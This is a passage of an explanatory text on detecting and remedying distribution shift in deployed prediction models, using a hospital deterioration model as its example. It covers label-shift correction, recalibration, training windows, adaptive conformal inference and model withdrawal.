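| Trained only on people up to 25, used on all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Trained on too many people up to 25, used on all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
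| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, aligned training | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The changed relation accounts for about three quarters of the loss in Maryland, with a standard error of only about one point. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data, they could train a new model that was 70% accurate in Maryland without using extra Maryland outcomes. But they knew education was missing because they had removed it themselves. An analyst who saw only the figure of 6.29 would have had to guess which variable to add.

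The two experiments on age needed different remedies. In one, the model was trained only on people up to 25, and collecting data on all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the other, the training data included some older people but too few, and giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data. Yet the last column is the largest part of the loss in both rows, because it combines rare cases with absent ones. A hospital with a large figure there should count how many of its earlier cases resemble the new patients before paying for new data.

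The satellite experiment is a practical case of the failure that Zhao and colleagues proved possible for aligned representations. A network trained on images from before 2013 was tested on classifying land use in images from 2016 or later. Aligned training reduced the losses from the changed mix of images. But with this training, the relation between the network's internal representation and land use differed between the two periods, and the aligned network was no more accurate on the new images than the ordinary one.

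### Tracing the change through the system

A large middle term doesn't show why the relation changed. The hospital would get one if doctors started giving antibiotics early, if a resistant strain spread, or if the laboratory feed began recording missing results as normal.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing a causal diagram of a system and its environment. Staff then check whether each variable changed more than its causes can explain. If patients are older and their blood results are worse overall but unchanged at each age, the change in age is the cause. If the results changed but the ages did not, something else must have changed between the patient and the record.

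Staff first look for a fault, such as a failed job or an outdated table, in the part of the system where the change first appears. They consider outside causes only if they find no fault. If the known outside causes don't explain the change either, the procedure ends with "cannot determine", because an undiscovered fault and a hidden confounder would look the same. The resistant strain could lead to this result. The paper is a proposal and a research agenda, so it contains no evidence of how often such a search succeeds.

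A year later, some of the same researchers studied how much the distinction between faults and real changes matters, in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026). Their example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls because people listen less, more of them will leave. But recorded listening can also fall because the software fails to match users to their listening records and fills in zeros, which doesn't change how many leave.

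They tried two existing methods of estimating the model's current performance without new outcomes. Importance weighting assumes the users changed. Optimal transport pairs new cases with old ones and uses the old outcomes, so it assumes only the recording changed. The table gives each method's average error in estimating F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cases caught.

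| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the change it assumes. When the other change happened, or both did, it did worse than assuming that performance had not changed.

Their own method reproduces both changes on old cases whose outcomes are known. If a fault has blanked half of the new blood results, the hospital blanks half of the old ones too. It then weights the old patients to match the new ones on columns that the fault did not affect, runs the model and counts the errors. Repeating the test with one fault repaired estimates how much that repair would help. On 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.7 points on average, compared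 with 2.6 for weighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change.

The estimated gains can also change which repair comes first. In week 6 of a 12-week simulation of the streaming service with five faults, failed matching of user profiles affected many users, but repairing it would have helped little. In week 12, updating a badly outdated table would have lowered F1.

But the researchers created these faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that the owner had identified every one. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled for a reason nobody established. Because the method takes the relation between inputs and outcome from old cases, it cannot detect a real concept shift, so the hospital would still need new outcomes for that.

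### Remedies and their conditions

| Remedy | When it suits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Values are missing, late or miscoded | The patients changed as well |
| Correct for a new outcome rate | Label shift | P(X\|Y) changed too |
| Reweight old cases | Covariate shift | Few old cases resemble the new ones, or P(Y\|X) changed |
| Recalibrate | Risks are wrong in the same way for everyone with a given score | Patients with the same score need different corrections |
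| Record the missing variable | A known hidden variable became more or less common | Nobody can recover its past values, or its effect changed |
| Collect outcomes from the target | P(Y\|X) changed, or new kinds of patient arrived | Outcomes are rare, slow or expensive |
| Retrain | There are enough outcomes from after the change | The model's own effects distort the new outcomes |
| Abstain for some patients | The records show which patients are unfamiliar | The change is in a hidden variable |
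| Withdraw the model | Staff do better without it | Staff no longer have another way to find these patients |

### Correcting for a new outcome rate

When only the frequency of the outcome has changed, the hospital can correct each prediction with a formula. Let π be the old outcome rate and π′ the new one. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

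The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. A patient's odds of deteriorating are the overall odds multiplied by P(X|Y=1)/P(X|Y=0), and label shift leaves that ratio unchanged.

Suppose the deterioration rate on one ward rises from 10% to 20%. The overall odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so every patient's odds rise by the same factor. A predicted risk of 30% means odds of 0.43, which become 0.96, or a risk of 49%.

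That is right only under label shift. If the rate doubled because the ward now admits more high-risk patients, but a patient with given readings has the same risk as before, the correct prediction is still 30%.

The hospital may be able to use the scores to tell these cases apart. Suppose the model gives 80% of the ward's patients a risk of 5% and the rest a risk of 30%, which averages 10%. If the deterioration rate rose to 20%, the share of patients with the higher score would rise from 20% to about 24% under label shift, but to 60% under covariate shift. If the hospital applied the label-shift formula under covariate shift, it would predict an average risk of 34% on a ward where 20% of patients deteriorate.

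With enough recent outcomes, estimating the correction is safer than calculating it from the two rates. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 adds 0.81 to the log-odds, and a regression on recent patients can estimate that constant. Under pure covariate shift, the estimate would be close to zero for a model that was well calibrated at every level of risk.

Full recalibration also estimates a slope, using the same equation as in the thirst study. This corrects predictions that are too extreme as well as ones that are too high or too low overall. As long as the slope is positive, recalibration can't change the order in which the model ranks patients, so it doesn't change AUROC. It also can't separate patients who have the same score. If half of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% now have a risk of 10% and the other half 30%, the average is still 20%, so recalibration leaves the prediction at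 20% for all of them.

### New outcomes

If the relation itself has changed, the hospital needs the variable behind the change, a proxy for that variable, or outcomes from after the change. Even a small number of outcomes can help. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models from one US state in another, across 7,650 pairings. They used a language model to turn each person's census record into a list of numbers and trained a small neural network on those numbers. When the task was to predict who has public health insurance, adjusting the network with labelled records from 32 people in the new state improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairings.

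The researchers used another 32 labelled people from the new state to choose the settings, so they used 64 in total. The hospital would need far more, because only about three patients deteriorate in every 64 admissions.

### How far back to train

A hospital that retrains a model has to choose how many old records to keep. After a change, old records bias the model towards the old relation. Without them, the model learns from fewer cases, so its estimates vary more by chance (higher variance).

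Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 past patients with a particular blood result, 30% of whom deteriorated, and then introduces early antibiotics. It sees about 17 more such patients a month. If the antibiotics cut the risk to 15%, an estimate from the new patients alone has a lower average squared error than one from all the patients once there are six new patients. If the risk falls only to 25%, the hospital needs about 80 new patients, which takes nearly five months.

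In general, let Δ be the change in the rate, m and n the numbers of old and new cases, and σ² the variance of a single outcome, taken as equal in both periods. Pooling all the cases gives the smaller average squared error when

Δ² < σ² × (1/n + 1/m)

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two periods. So old records improve the estimate only if the change is smaller than one standard error, which is too small for a test to detect reliably. If a test clearly shows a difference in some group, the hospital should stop pooling old and new patients when estimating that group's risk.

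When the rate drifts steadily, by δ a month, the best window for estimating the current rate is

w = (2σ² / Nδ²)^(1/3) months

where N is the number of cases a month. With 1,667 admissions a month and a rate near 5%, this is about four months if the rate drifts by 0.1 percentage points a month, and 18 months if it drifts by 0.01. A model with 50 inputs has much more to estimate than one rate, so it needs a longer window. A window of less than a year also leaves out some of the seasons.

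A hospital can also keep the old records but give more weight to those that resemble recent patients. In *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) compared this with weighting all records equally and with training on recent patients only. They used data on 166,394 Swedish patients who had survived a heart attack to predict cardiac arrest outside hospital in the next 90 days. Only 351 patients had one, so by a standard formula a model with seven predictors needed at least 33,123 patients.

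Weighting worked best when recent patients were too few and partly resembled the earlier ones, with a calibration slope of 0.98. With enough recent patients, training on them alone gave a slope of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for weighting. When the recent and earlier patients differed completely, weighting and training on recent patients alone did equally well, with slopes of 0.77 for a small recent sample and 0.94 for a large one. This is expected because weighting gives almost no weight to earlier patients who resemble nobody in the recent group.

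With so few cardiac arrests, differences like 0.95 against 0.92 may be due to chance. Elayan and colleagues also measured performance on the recent patients they had used for training, statistically correcting for overfitting, and did not test the models on a later period. Their weighting relies on P(Y|X) being the same in both periods. The outcome rate had also changed, so they added a period indicator to the models trained on all the data. The indicator shifts the log-odds of every patient in a given period by the same amount.

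The hospital can choose between windows by training a model on each and testing it on the latest months, which it leaves out of training. If it knows the date of the change, it can start the window there. It should still keep the older records, because the old conditions may return.

Vovk and colleagues suggest splitting the training data into three parts, running a separate betting test with each, and retraining when any test's capital reaches 100. The chance of ever retraining on a false alarm is then at most 3%.

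### Adaptive conformal inference

Finding the cause of a decline takes time, and the hospital may want a reliable margin of error in the meantime. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) provides one that holds for any sequence of patients.

Their method suits a model that predicts a number, such as length of stay. Ordinary conformal prediction uses the model's errors on past patients who were not in its training data. If 90% of those errors were under three days, the next patient's interval extends three days either side of the prediction. When past and future patients are exchangeable, about 90% of stays fall inside their intervals, but after a shift the share can be much lower.

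The adaptive version changes the width as outcomes arrive. Let α be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and let αₜ be the level it uses for patient t, so that the interval covers a share 1 − αₜ of past errors. After each outcome,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a step of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

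After T patients, the average miss rate satisfies

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

If the level starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. After 1,000 patients, the average miss rate is therefore within 0.18 of the target, which guarantees only that at most 28% of intervals miss. After 10,000 patients, which this hospital takes six months to reach, the miss rate is within 0.018 of the target, or between about 8% and 12%.

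The proof doesn't use probability. If the level falls below 0, the interval includes every possible length of stay, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If the level goes above 1, the interval is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its net change is γ times the sum of the terms α − errₜ, so that sum stays bounded too, and dividing by T gives the result.

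Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate each day. With a fixed level, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell far below 90% in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over any two-year period stayed within the range that chance would produce. They show results for only four of the 12 shares they examined, which they chose because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

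The guarantee holds only on average across patients. A method that gave nine patients in ten an infinitely wide interval and the tenth an empty one would have the right average coverage but be useless. The intervals could also miss 1% of younger patients and 46% of older ones, which averages 10% if one patient in five is older. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

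It is also of little use for the hospital's original model. Because only 5% of patients deteriorate, a rule that predicts "no deterioration" for everyone is already wrong less than 10% of the time.

A larger step tightens the bound but makes the intervals less stable. With a step of 0.05, average coverage is within 0.019 of the target after 1,000 patients, but one miss moves the level by 0.045. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states, without proof, a theorem that a closely related method with a constant step never settles, even on i.i.d. data. Its chance of covering the next case keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, although such extreme swings should be very rare with a small step. If the model converges, steps that shrink at a suitable rate let the method converge too, but it then reacts more slowly to a late change.

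Gibbs and Candès also bounded the short-term error, but only for a hidden Markov process with a shift of known size and a fixed model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes all three conditions, but deriving a bound on coverage from its result still requires assuming that coverage changes smoothly with the level.

All these methods need each patient's actual length of stay, which the hospital learns only at discharge. If stays suddenly get longer, the patients who stay longest are the last to affect the width of the intervals.

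### Abstaining and withdrawing

The hospital can also keep the model for most patients and have it abstain for the rest. If the records contain only doses of 10 mg and 20 mg, the hospital can set the model to give no score for patients on 15 mg. Staff then have to assess those patients themselves, so abstaining is practical only if there are few of them. It doesn't protect against the resistant strain, because the strain doesn't show in the records.

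Before withdrawing the whole model, the hospital needs to compare it with whatever would replace it. A model whose error rate has risen from 8% to 13% may still find patients whom nurses would miss, especially if it still ranks patients as well as before. The hospital can make the comparison by running a simple fallback, such as a score based on a few vital signs, on the same recent patients. It should keep that fallback working from the day it releases the model, since nurses who have relied on the model for two years may no longer make the checks that it replaced.
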